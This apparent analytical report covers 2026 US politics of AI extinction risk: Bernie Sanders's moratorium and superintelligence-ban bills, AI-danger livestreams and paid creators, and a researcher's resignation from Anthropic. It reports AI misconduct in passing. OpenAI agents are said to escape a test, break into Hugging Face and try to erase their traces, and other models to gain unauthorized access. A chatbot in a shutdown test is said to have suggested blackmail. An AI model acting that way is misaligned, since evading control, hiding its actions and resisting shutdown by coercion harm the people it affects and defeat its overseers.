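The moratorium would also slow AI only indirectly. Companies could keep training better models in their existing data centers, or they could build new ones abroad. To try to prevent them from building abroad, the bill would forbid exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect people from AI's dangers, including "existential risks", according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

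A data center is easier to campaign against than a superintelligence, because voters can see it. The radio host Dean Obeidallah, who says he finds AI itself complex, makes this point in *If you don't think AI can wipe out humanity* (2026). Sanders and Steve Bannon have both campaigned against data centers. But people who object to data centers because of their electricity bills may not fear AI at all, so Sanders claims too much when he cites this opposition as evidence of support for his wider views. He has also been careless with the evidence, saying in March that more than 100 communities had enacted moratoriums and in June that more than 50 had.

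The bill went to Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee and had not moved by June, according to CongressDocket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

### China and public ownership

In April Sanders hosted American and Chinese AI scientists at the Capitol, an event that Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026) mentions. He had already told the Senate that nobody should win a race to build an AI that destroys the planet. Inviting Chinese scientists meant he could show that some experts on the other side of that race were worried too. It was a modest start, since scientists can't commit the Chinese government to anything.

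Sanders also still wanted the public to share the benefits of AI. In June he introduced a bill to give the public 50 percent of the stock of the largest AI companies. He told the Senate that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and would pay out 5 percent a year (Congressional Record, 2026). That is about $350 billion a year, or roughly $1,000 for each person in the country. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions that hurt ordinary people.

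This plan doesn't fit well with a fear of human extinction. The commission could stop a company from building something dangerous, but every American would be a shareholder whose yearly payment depended on AI companies doing well. A politician who saw AI mainly as a threat to human survival would probably hesitate to give voters a financial reason to want more of it.

### "Stand by your words"

OpenAI's models carried out their cyberattack the next month. On August 10 Sanders wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and asked them to pause AI development. Sanders (2026) pointed out that all three companies had now reported models escaping their control, and that scientists had just used AI to create new viruses for the first time. He cited Bengio, who had called the escapes a wake-up call, and the head of the CIA, who had compared AI models to "digital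 nuclear weapons".

In this letter Sanders argued for the pause entirely on the grounds of danger, without mentioning jobs, wages or inequality. He said the companies had reached the point at which they had promised to stop, writing "That moment is here". OpenAI had said it would halt development if its models reached a "critical" level of ability before strong safeguards were in place, and Meta and Anthropic had made similar commitments.

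Sanders's case was weaker than it sounded, because the promises were conditional and he didn't show that any company's conditions had been met. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026) also notes that one of the three companies had "already hit pause" that week. Still, a company that writes its own conditions and decides when they have been met can avoid stopping for a long time, which is a good reason for someone else to decide.

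He warned that if the companies did nothing, "my colleagues and I in the U.S. Senate will" act, but he named no colleagues. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) connects the letter to the coming elections, in which some candidates were borrowing his arguments. Two weeks later he asked Vermonters for their opinions, although he had already demanded a pause. He told them in *Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters’ views on AI, robotics technology* (Sanders, 2026) that nobody had any "magical answers".

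### What the ban would do

On September 3 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They unveiled the bill later that month. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models.

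*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, counts an AI system as superintelligence if it meets either of two definitions. The first covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government.

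A new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban, with advice from a board of experts. The agency would monitor frontier models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, a term Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The United States would also have to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to stop superintelligence from being built anywhere (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

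How long the pause lasted would depend a lot on who ran the agency. The president nominates the heads of cabinet departments, so Donald Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, could choose someone who would end the pause quickly with a few weak rules. A president who wanted the pause to last could have the agency take years to write the rules.

### The December speech

Casar asked for hearings on the bill in September, and after the November elections Sanders asked the new Democratic majority to pass both the bill and the data-center moratorium. On December 2 he called AI "a national emergency" on the Senate floor, though only a president can legally declare one. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* reports that he was calling on Trump to act, but he addresses Congress in the passages it quotes, and "Mr. President" is how senators address the presiding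 officer.

A year and a half earlier, Sanders's most important issue had been who would get the money. He still talked about jobs, privacy, children and democracy, but he now said that his "greatest concern" was AI's effect on "the very future of the human race", according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*.

He also cited new evidence, including recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email. He said an OpenAI agent had hacked Australia's health care system, and called this the first known case of a rogue AI breaching a government. He again quoted Hinton and Bengio, as well as Amodei and Musk. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he told people not to take his opinion, since he was not an expert, but said he listened to the experts. He also noted that voters in 46 of 47 communities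 had just backed limits on data centers.

Anthropic had made news that week. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) says that the company was halting development of its most advanced models. Phillips's *Call Me A Radical* (2026) describes a smaller step, a delay of at least six weeks before the company begins the first stage of training its next model.

Sanders compared AI to an unsafe toy or a restaurant that makes its customers sick, and said the authorities would quickly deal with either. The comparison works for the cyberattacks, which have happened, but less well for extinction, which nobody can observe beforehand. ControlAI's comparison with new drugs, which companies must test before selling them, would have served him better.

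### The objections

The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one, which requires a system to far exceed the best humans. Under the bill, a system that matched people at a broad range of tasks would count, although Sanders and Casar wrote in their press release of systems that "surpass" human intelligence. They don't say in their summary whether they mean the best people or average ones. Today's chatbots write, translate, program and pass professional exams, so a prosecutor could argue that some of them are already illegal. The second half of the definition is closer to what people fear, but under it, as under Alex Sobel's bill in Britain, a company could break the law before it knew what its model could do. The agency would have to settle these questions in detailed rules, and companies would challenge those rules in court.

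Cruz's objection that China would pull ahead also applies to the bill. Sanders replies that China is worried too. Common Dreams quotes Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety startup, calling it "a loser attitude" to give up on international policy too soon. Neither reply solves the problem that the American pause would start immediately, while the agreements would still have to be negotiated. Export controls could slow China in the meantime, but they might also make its government less willing to sign an agreement.

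Supporters of rapid development say that superintelligent systems could cure diseases, deal with climate change and end scarcity. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who wants to stop work on superintelligence, told Obeidallah that people could get most of the benefits from narrow tools, such as an AI built to work on a particular cancer. The ban would not cover such tools, but the pause might, because Sanders and Casar don't define "advanced AI" in their summary. Sanders says he is no Luddite and that he would "rather be safe than sorry", but a pause would also do harm if it delayed a model that would have helped to find a treatment.

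Some people on the left think superintelligence is the wrong thing to worry about. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that there was no risk of superintelligence coming, and that the real danger was "the technofascists" who control AI. Sanders told the Senate that critics who call him an alarmist are asking the public to trust the honesty of billionaires. This doesn't address Prescod-Weinstein's objection, because she doesn't trust the billionaires either.

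The bill's definition gives Sanders a better answer. In his February and March speeches, he presented OpenAI's goal as a threat to workers, quoting its charter's description of systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system would almost certainly match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would cover it. The definition's breadth makes it vague, but it also lets Sanders use the same law to protect jobs and prevent a takeover.

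### A new reason or a new policy

We can test whether the fear of extinction changed what Sanders wanted by asking what each of his proposals would achieve if AI could never escape human control.

| Proposal | If AI can't escape control | If it can |
|---|---|---|
| 32-hour week (2025) | Gives workers a share of the gains | Does nothing |
| Data-center moratorium (March 2026) | Protects communities and gives workers bargaining power | Slows development indirectly |
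| Half public ownership (June 2026) | Pays dividends and gives the public a vote | Lets a commission block dangerous projects |
| Pause (August 2026) | Delays both job losses and benefits | Buys time to write rules |
| Ban (September 2026) | Forbids the systems most able to replace workers | Forbids the systems most able to take over |

Sanders could have made the first three proposals for the sake of workers and communities alone. Extinction was mostly an added reason for the moratorium, which he suggested on CNN while asking what people would do without jobs. But he asked for the pause weeks after the July cyberattack, in a letter that had nothing to do with work, so the danger seems to have changed his policy. He still has the same opponents and still describes them as oligarchs.

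His distrust of executives also makes his use of their warnings a little odd. He thinks they care only about wealth and power, yet he quotes them at length on how many jobs AI will replace and how dangerous it is. In March he asked whether Musk was exaggerating and answered that he didn't know. Hinton and Bengio are better sources for his purposes because they have less commercial interest in AI. But he no longer mentions experts who are less worried, though he did in 2025.

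Sanders has reached the third step of commitment, introducing a bill, but neither the moratorium nor the ban has come to a vote. Both bills lapse on January 3. He plans to reintroduce the ban that month, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. The moratorium could meet the one-year test in March, and the ban will meet it in September 2027 if he still supports it then.

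The ban has little chance of becoming law soon. The Associated Press lists the leading Democratic proposals as safety standards, independent evaluations, incident reports, transparency rules and perhaps a kill switch, and Democrats have not reached a consensus even on those. Sanders would also need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster or a veto. An advocacy group called Irreplaceable has begun a seven-figure campaign for a halt to frontier AI development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The campaign may help him gain support among the public sooner than in the Senate.

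This position has done Sanders little political harm so far. He won re-election in 2024 and doesn't face voters again until 2030, and the industry and the president already opposed him. His choice would be harder if construction unions fought the moratorium to protect their members' work on data centers, because he would have to weigh those jobs against the danger. If Democrats offer him a law that requires only testing, he may have to choose between supporting it as a first step and opposing it because it lets the companies continue. He may also have to decide whether to support a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself, which Amodei, one of the executives he distrusts, has called for.

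## Podcasts, video creators and livestreamed commentary

On April 24, 2026, Sanders announced on X that he would host American and Chinese AI scientists. A few hours later Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who hosts the YouTube show Doom Debates, read the announcement aloud to about 50 live viewers. In *Live Q&A*, he called it "pretty crazy" to hear a senator use the language he and his allies had used for over a decade. He guessed that Sanders had been "Yudkowsky-pilled", or won over to the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares.

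Shapira isn't much of a Sanders fan, but he said the senator was acting sanely on the most important issue and that he might vote for him. He was especially pleased that Sanders's poster mentioned an "existential threat" and not unemployment. The livestream made Sanders sound like a newer and more complete convert than he was. He had already told the Senate in February that he was worried about an existential threat, and he was still campaigning about jobs too.

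Shapira had seen the announcement because Soares had shared it with praise, so Shapira's viewers heard Sanders's words along with approval from two people they probably trusted already. People who spend two hours watching Doom Debates usually already believe that AI is dangerous, so for most of them this elite cue was probably about Sanders rather than about AI.

Viewers could also argue back. One caller, Will Lancer, spent about 35 minutes questioning the claim that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any goals. Another suggested training AI on an invented world, so that it would know too little about people to manipulate them. Shapira replied that a superintelligence would notice signs that people were hiding things from it. A third viewer, EJJ, sent objections with donations of $9.99. He thought AI would probably remain a tool, and that the surveillance needed to control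 it might help bad actors more than it slowed development. Shapira disagreed but, in the kind of admission short clips rarely include, said the central off switch he wanted would hurt the economy and make it harder to cure cancer.

Shapira had bet $500 that US unemployment would reach at least 6.4 percent by April 2028. In a poll of live viewers, 60 percent took his side and 27 percent took his opponent's, while his chance of winning on Manifold, a prediction market, was 27 percent. Only 15 people voted in the poll, so the gap between the poll and the market may not mean much, but viewers' agreement with a host doesn't show that he has persuaded anyone.

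### The streamer who raised his estimate

Earlier in 2026 Shapira had a more skeptical guest, Steven Bonnell, a political streamer known as Destiny, with millions of followers. At the start of *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*, Destiny puts the chance of human extinction from any cause in the next hundred years below 1 percent. About an hour later he says there is a 5 percent chance that AI will doom humanity within twenty years.

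The later estimate covers only one cause and a period a fifth as long, so it should have been smaller. If Destiny meant both estimates literally, he changed his mind by more than the difference between them. But he probably didn't mean them literally, as he told Shapira that he was "vibing" his estimates and had not reasoned his way to them.

His other answers also suggest that he didn't calculate the 5 percent figure. He guessed a 15 to 25 percent chance of a serious warning event in the next five to ten years, and a 90 percent chance that people would then get AI under control. Multiplying 15 or 25 percent by the remaining 10 percent gives a risk of only 1.5 to 2.5 percent. That excludes disasters that come without warning or after those ten years, so 5 percent is still possible.

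Shapira also made it awkward to give a low number. He returned to the question several times, cheered when Destiny said 5 percent, and told him this was the lower edge of the "sane zone". Destiny then said his views had hardly changed. His estimate looks a lot like a non-attitude, even though he had thought about some of the arguments for years.

He mostly agreed with Shapira on those arguments. He accepted that an advanced AI could hack or manipulate its way to power, and that intelligence would not make it kind, since intelligent humans farm animals. He was optimistic because the world saw what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki and has not used them in war since. He hoped that a small AI disaster would have the same effect, and he thought data centers would be as hard to hide as the machines that enrich uranium.

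Shapira answered that a superintelligence might eventually run on a laptop, because the human brain needs only about 20 watts. That is speculative, and if true, it undermines his own proposal, because an off switch for data centers can't stop a program on somebody's laptop. Shapira conceded that he would still expect the worst even if he got what he asked for. Destiny's hope and Shapira's off switch both depend on advanced AI continuing to need a lot of visible equipment.

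Destiny also said in advance that if he saw AI carry out some kind of hacking attack, his estimate would probably go up by 20 or 30 points almost at once. OpenAI's models carried out such an attack that July, so by his own rule he should now be at 25 to 35 percent. Asking him for his current estimate would help show whether the debate had a lasting effect.

### "Wow... oh my God"

On September 9, 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, the BBC program Newsnight interviewed Geoffrey Hinton. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked whether there was a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade (NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026)). Hinton said that nobody knew how to estimate this, because people had never before created beings that might soon be smarter than they are. He thought it would be very foolish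 to assume that the risk was as low as 1 percent, and 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" to him. Then he repeated that nobody really knew, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*

Derbyshire repeated the 10 percent without the caveat, and he said yes. "Wow... oh my God", she said.

She then asked how AI could kill everyone, the question García Martínez expects from legislators. Hinton said it wasn't worth speculating, since something much smarter than people would have so many ways to do it. When Derbyshire insisted on an example, he said AI could cause chaos just by talking to people, and could design viruses or carry out cyberattacks. A skeptic might fairly find this unsatisfying, because none of these examples shows how everyone would die.

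The BBC's post on X quoted the 10 percent figure, his "yes" and her reaction, but not his remark that nobody knew. The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) collects replies to the post. One person wrote that things were getting real when presenters broke character, and another got chills from Derbyshire's reaction. Hardly any of the replies discussed whether 10 percent was right. The Poke is a humor site that picks entertaining posts, so these replies are not a fair sample of the audience.

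Derbyshire's reaction probably affected people because presenters are supposed to stay calm. Viewers who know her can tell that it was unusual, and an unplanned gasp is harder to dismiss as marketing than an executive's warning. Her reaction was a good sign that an intelligent person without technical training found the number shocking. But she had no more evidence than her viewers did, so it didn't indicate that the number was correct.

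Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the number is based on neither science nor research, and that coming from a scientist doesn't make it scientific, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Hinton replied in October that he gives a number to show that the danger is serious, not to predict anything, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10 percent chance of overturning. That is a reasonable defense of worrying, but Hinton also concedes part of Huang's point. In the same interview he put the risk at 10 to 20 percent over the next few decades, while on Newsnight he had accepted 10 percent for a single decade. Both can be true if most of the danger comes early, but a viewer who treats either figure as a measurement assumes more precision than Hinton does.

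A later Newsnight clip spread even though it contained nothing about AI. The program was discussing the US-China race to develop AI, and the presenter, Matt Chorley, asked the journalist Ailbhe Rea what Westminster could do. Another guest, the former Conservative minister Rory Stewart, swiveled in his chair and stared at her for about four seconds. The Irish Times' *The eyes have it* (2026) reports that the stare became a meme and people invented situations in which it might have happened. Chorley's friends and family, who don't usually watch the program, sent him the clip. The article doesn't include what Rea said about AI.

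The funny or striking moment in Derbyshire's clip was also its warning, so anyone who shared it passed the warning on, which helped the clip last. The next week, The Poke's *Donald Trump said that the only control needed over AI* (2026) made fun of Trump's "hoax" posts and opened with Derbyshire to remind readers what Trump was denying.

### Small audiences and large ones

These audiences vary widely in size. The May livestream described in Shapira (2026) began with a handful of people. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a video that became one of the most-watched warnings about AI, made by Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species covers AI danger.

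| Broadcast or video | Audience | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Doom Debates livestream, May 2026 | 11 on YouTube at the start, 36 on X a few minutes later | Shapira |
| Doom Debates livestream, April 2026 | About 50 near the end | Shapira |
| All videos on ControlAI's own channel, 2025 and 2026 | Just over 8,000 views | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Yudkowsky's debate with an anonymous opponent, hosted by Shapira | 15,000 views on YouTube | Shapira |
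| Episode of SciShow that ControlAI sponsored | 1.8 million views | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc* | 5.8 million views | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Spartz's video on an Anthropic experiment | 10 million views | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

The livestream figures show how many people were watching at one moment, while the others show how many ever started the video. Shapira also publishes recordings of his livestreams, so their final audience is larger than the table suggests. Even so, the host of a live show on AI danger can feel part of a mass movement when fewer people are watching than would fill a school classroom.

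Spartz's video was about a test in which Anthropic's chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which he based on a detail in Anthropic's research paper. He told other creators that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Someone who saw only the new title would probably not guess that the murder was part of a company's experiment.

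### Who pays the creators

Groups worried about extinction have started to recruit and train video creators. The best-documented program is the Frame Fellowship in San Francisco, which offered its first fellows flights, housing, meals, a stipend and help with production, according to *The Frame Fellowship*. In return, 60 percent of what they made during the eight weeks had to be about AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly talks about jobs, and about 70 percent of her audience are women.

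*The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, by one of Frame's founders, reports that 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, made over 260 pieces of content between January and March 2026. The founder estimates that these got more than 7 million views, an average of about 27,000 each, though a few successful videos may account for most of them. About 60 percent of the fellows later received money or contracts from groups such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. The mentors included Shapira's show, Species and the YouTuber Rob Miles, who had 168,000 subscribers around that time, according to a funding request on Manifund.

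A second group of 14 began in September. *Meet the Fellows* says that several would work directly with AI safety organizations. The group includes a former CNBC correspondent and a video journalist who has worked for the BBC and CNN.

A rival bootcamp is called Plz Don't Kill Us. The writer Aella, one of the people behind it, complained that she had watched "nerds try to communicate" and fail. Transformer's article *Plz Don't Kill Us* calls the bootcamp's theory of how videos will lead to change "a bit nebulous".

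Other groups pay for airtime on channels that people already watch. ControlAI's sponsored SciShow episode got more than 200 times as many views as everything on ControlAI's own channel. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. According to *Digital Media Accelerator*, the money can go to YouTube explainers, daily TikTok news, newsletters or podcasts.

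Hank Green, who presents SciShow and accepted ControlAI's sponsorship for an episode, doesn't fully share the group's fear. He told the newspaper that he leaned toward thinking it was silly to believe AI would kill people, but that he took several views seriously and wanted his viewers to hear them. He has also interviewed Sanders and critics of AI hype without a sponsor. Viewers who take their cue from Green may still think he is more worried than he is.

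These programs have drawn criticism. The Philadelphia Inquirer says that most AI experts in universities and companies see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger, though it doesn't cite a survey. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because polls showed that people were already more worried than excited about AI in 2021, well before anyone was running creator bootcamps.

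Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed alarmist rhetoric after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. An account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One attack can't show that such warnings generally lead to violence, but a creator who tells millions of people that a few executives may kill them should consider that a listener might respond violently.

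Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, has nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks many people in AI safety are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy thinks the money on both sides has polarized policymakers at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

### "American-made AI"

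The industry's supporters pay creators too. Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that the nonprofit had used outside firms to reach left-of-center influencers. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns against big technology companies, says the firms were looking for audiences interested in "left-leaning female lifestyle and family", and that viewers were not told who was paying.

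On April 1, one of these influencers, Melissa Strahle, posted an Instagram video of herself in front of an American flag. She said AI helped her focus on what mattered and that the country should invest in "American-made AI", according to AI Directory's summary of the WIRED report. The wider campaign encouraged people to worry about China.

Strahle's video is almost a mirror image of the SciShow episode. Each sponsor wanted someone familiar to take its message to people who would never visit its website. A lifestyle influencer is perhaps a stranger choice than a science presenter, since her followers have no reason to think she knows more about AI than they do. But they may like her and feel they know her, which could matter more than expertise.

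Tech Oversight also cites research linking Leading the Future to a fake news site, where AI bots allegedly posed as reporters to gather damaging information about the industry's critics. The research comes from the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. The accusations may well be true, but both groups have a side in this dispute, and they use creators too. One of Frame's autumn fellows, for example, was going to make videos with the Midas Project.

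### What viewers get to know

American rules require influencers to disclose clearly when someone has paid for a post. TikTok goes further and bans paid political content, including posts that creators make for a fee, according to FOMO Daily's *AI money is moving from the lab to the voter's feed*. The article also says that a creator can label a post as an ad without making clear which organization is paying. A follower who sees only the word "ad" under a video about American AI can't tell whether a software company or a super PAC paid for it.

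Fellowships are harder to disclose than single sponsorships. If a sponsor buys one episode, the presenter can say so in that episode. But if a program pays for her housing and meals for two months and introduces her to future funders, the support isn't tied to any one video. In *What the Chorus Creator Controversy Really Teaches Us*, Shira discusses a similar argument over Chorus, a program that funded political creators. The creators it funded said that nobody had silenced them. Shira replies that people who want the money to continue may adjust what they say without noticing, and that audiences now expect to hear about programs and affiliations as well as individual ads.

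The AI safety groups have been more open than Build American AI in one respect. Frame publishes descriptions of its fellows and their placements, and the Future of Life Institute states its budget on a public application form. But most people who see a fellow's video on TikTok will never read a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, so they need the information in the video or on the creator's profile.

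### What a dollar of attention buys

Funders of these videos have tried to estimate which ones are worth the money. Manifund's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, by Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, compares a number of channels by minutes watched per dollar. It weights those minutes by the quality of the audience, how faithfully the video conveys its message, and how well that message fits the goals of AI safety.

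As an invented example, suppose a video costs $10,000 and 300,000 people watch an average of four minutes each. That is 1.2 million minutes, or 120 per dollar. Mox, which planned its own creator fellowship, claimed about the same figure for AI safety videos in general and called it "attention arbitrage". If the three weights are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the score falls to about 43. If someone raises the first weight, which rates the audience, from 0.5 to 2 because many congressional aides watch, the same video scores about 173. Rankings can therefore depend heavily on how the person calculating the score values the audience.

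*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* supports the three weights but argues that minutes are the wrong thing to count if the goal is for people to act. This is a serious problem, because a minute counts the same whether the viewer was persuaded, already agreed or wasn't paying attention. Even action may not be enough, since emails from ControlAI's subscribers led to very few signatures from legislators.

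These video and livestream figures measure reach and cost. None compares people who watched with similar people who didn't, so they can't show that a creator changed anyone's mind. In an experiment by Page and colleagues, people who saw a climate film gave more money to lobbying groups than people who hadn't, which gives some reason for optimism. But the researchers chose who would watch that film, whereas people choose which creators to follow, and they may trust Green or Destiny partly because they have listened to them for years.

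Researchers could run a better test by recruiting people who don't follow any AI channels, paying a random half to watch one for two months, and asking everyone the same questions at the end and again later. To measure the effect of a host, they could have some participants watch a stranger make the same argument. To measure the effect of a reaction like Derbyshire's, they could show one group the clip, another the full interview, and a third Hinton's words without her response. If the first group became as worried as the second, her gasp would have raised concern about as much as his argument did.

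### When politicians name their source

Politicians are also part of the audience, and some say what they read or heard. Lord Fairfax names a book, Cruz names his own podcast, and Vance names *AI 2027*. Sanders mostly credits researchers such as Hinton, not Yudkowsky, who was Shapira's guess.

An honest politician can still be wrong about what changed his mind. People remember a frightening film or conversation better than a series of memos, and it makes a better story for an interviewer. A politician may also mention a book that voters admire and leave out the lobbyist who gave it to him. So it helps to check what he did before and after the film, conversation or book he credits.

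Fairfax's account is fairly credible, since he was raising AI in the Lords long before there was a campaign to join. Cruz and Vance opposed strict AI rules before and after encountering their sources, so those sources seem to have affected what they talk about more than what they want the government to do.

Politicians can also influence viewers. Sanders was already alarmed about AI when he appeared in a viral video with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now studies how AI evades control, and the senator's concern might have helped persuade people watching. A show can also put pressure on politicians who never watch it. When a guest on Bannon's *War Room* asked viewers to call their senators about the ban on state AI laws, those calls could put pressure on senators whatever they believed about AI.

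## A resignation at Anthropic and the response in Congress, September 2026

In September 2026 a 27-year-old researcher posted a thread on X that got Congress's attention in about two days. His main appeal was to other researchers, whereas Bannon's guest had to ask viewers to call the Senate.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data before engineers refine it. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes much of his thread, in which he wrote that both companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and were "gambling with our lives". He said the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private.

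He also tried to explain why such people keep building it. He thought many at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to build it first.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. He said the risk from present models was low, but he worried about what they might lead to once AI speeds up its own development.

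Coxon and Hubinger made different claims, but news reports soon blurred the difference. Coxon described what his colleagues thought could happen by about 2030 and gave no probability. Hubinger gave his own probability for the period to around 2036. WLRN quoted Coxon as saying that AI could "kill us all in a decade", which gives his warning Hubinger's time frame. Politicians can reasonably wait for the next Congress if they think there are ten years left, but may not want to if they think there are four.

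### Why this warning spread

People with better credentials had said much the same before. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's resignation with earlier warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, and Leike's post, which said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, and about 1 million people saw it in two days. Coxon's thread passed 110 million views within the week, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

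These are counts of how often X displayed a post, so one person can be counted several times, and many of those counted won't have read it. Even so, the eighteen-to-one gap between Coxon and Leike is too large to dismiss.

Lichtenberg thinks the public was more ready to listen. In 2023 most people were still amazed by ChatGPT, and hardly anyone was protesting against data centers. Polls showed opinion turning against data centers in February and March 2026, just as attention to Sharma's warning was fading. By September, 77 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, had moved over the summer to pause or restrict new data centers.

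The summer had also provided an example of AI out of control. In July, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. They tried to erase the record of what they had done, according to NDTV Profit's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) says the break-in gave people a tangible case of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorized access to real systems as well.

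But the data centers and the break-in can't be the whole explanation. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The public was already hostile to data centers and had just heard about the escape, and the signatories were far more senior than Coxon. Yet the letter, which used policy language, caused much less of a stir than Coxon, who said in one sentence that AI could kill everyone.

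Two other safety researchers still at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, immediately and publicly backed his account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Companies usually say that a departing employee has misunderstood something, but here current employees confirmed what he said. It is hard to think of an earlier resignation at an AI company where that happened so quickly.

Luck probably helped too. Lichtenberg cites the availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process by which a belief seems more plausible each time people hear it, with or without new evidence. A true warning can start this process as easily as a false one.

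Information cascades are also particularly relevant to Congress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members start out undecided about a warning, and that each has a private hunch that is right 60 percent of the time. Two members follow their hunches and say they are alarmed. A third has a hunch that the warning is wrong, but two hunches outweigh one, so he should still put the chance that it is sound at 60 percent. He says he is alarmed too. A fourth member sees three alarmed colleagues, but the third would have said he was alarmed whatever his hunch, so only the first two give her any evidence about the warning. So when dozens of legislators react to the same post within three days, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

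### The objections to Coxon

Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who had reported on the AI industry's payments to influencers, accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". She wanted proof of specific acts of negligence so that someone could correct them, and predicted that general alarm would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon had revealed nothing about either company that was not already public. Forlini mostly agreed, pointing out that Coxon had named no project to shut down and no manager who should leave. She said she had no idea what to tell a worried friend.

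Coxon's answers suggest that he had no scandal to reveal. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared what the company would do as the race tightened, because people under pressure skip steps. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that neither company "is acting responsibly", unless he thinks taking part in the race is itself irresponsible. That seems to be what he meant, and screenshots couldn't prove or disprove it.

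His proposals were also more specific than his critics acknowledge. He wanted American companies to agree on a pace of AI development, and said preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He did not say who would enforce such a ban, but legislators who wanted to act already had several bills to choose from.

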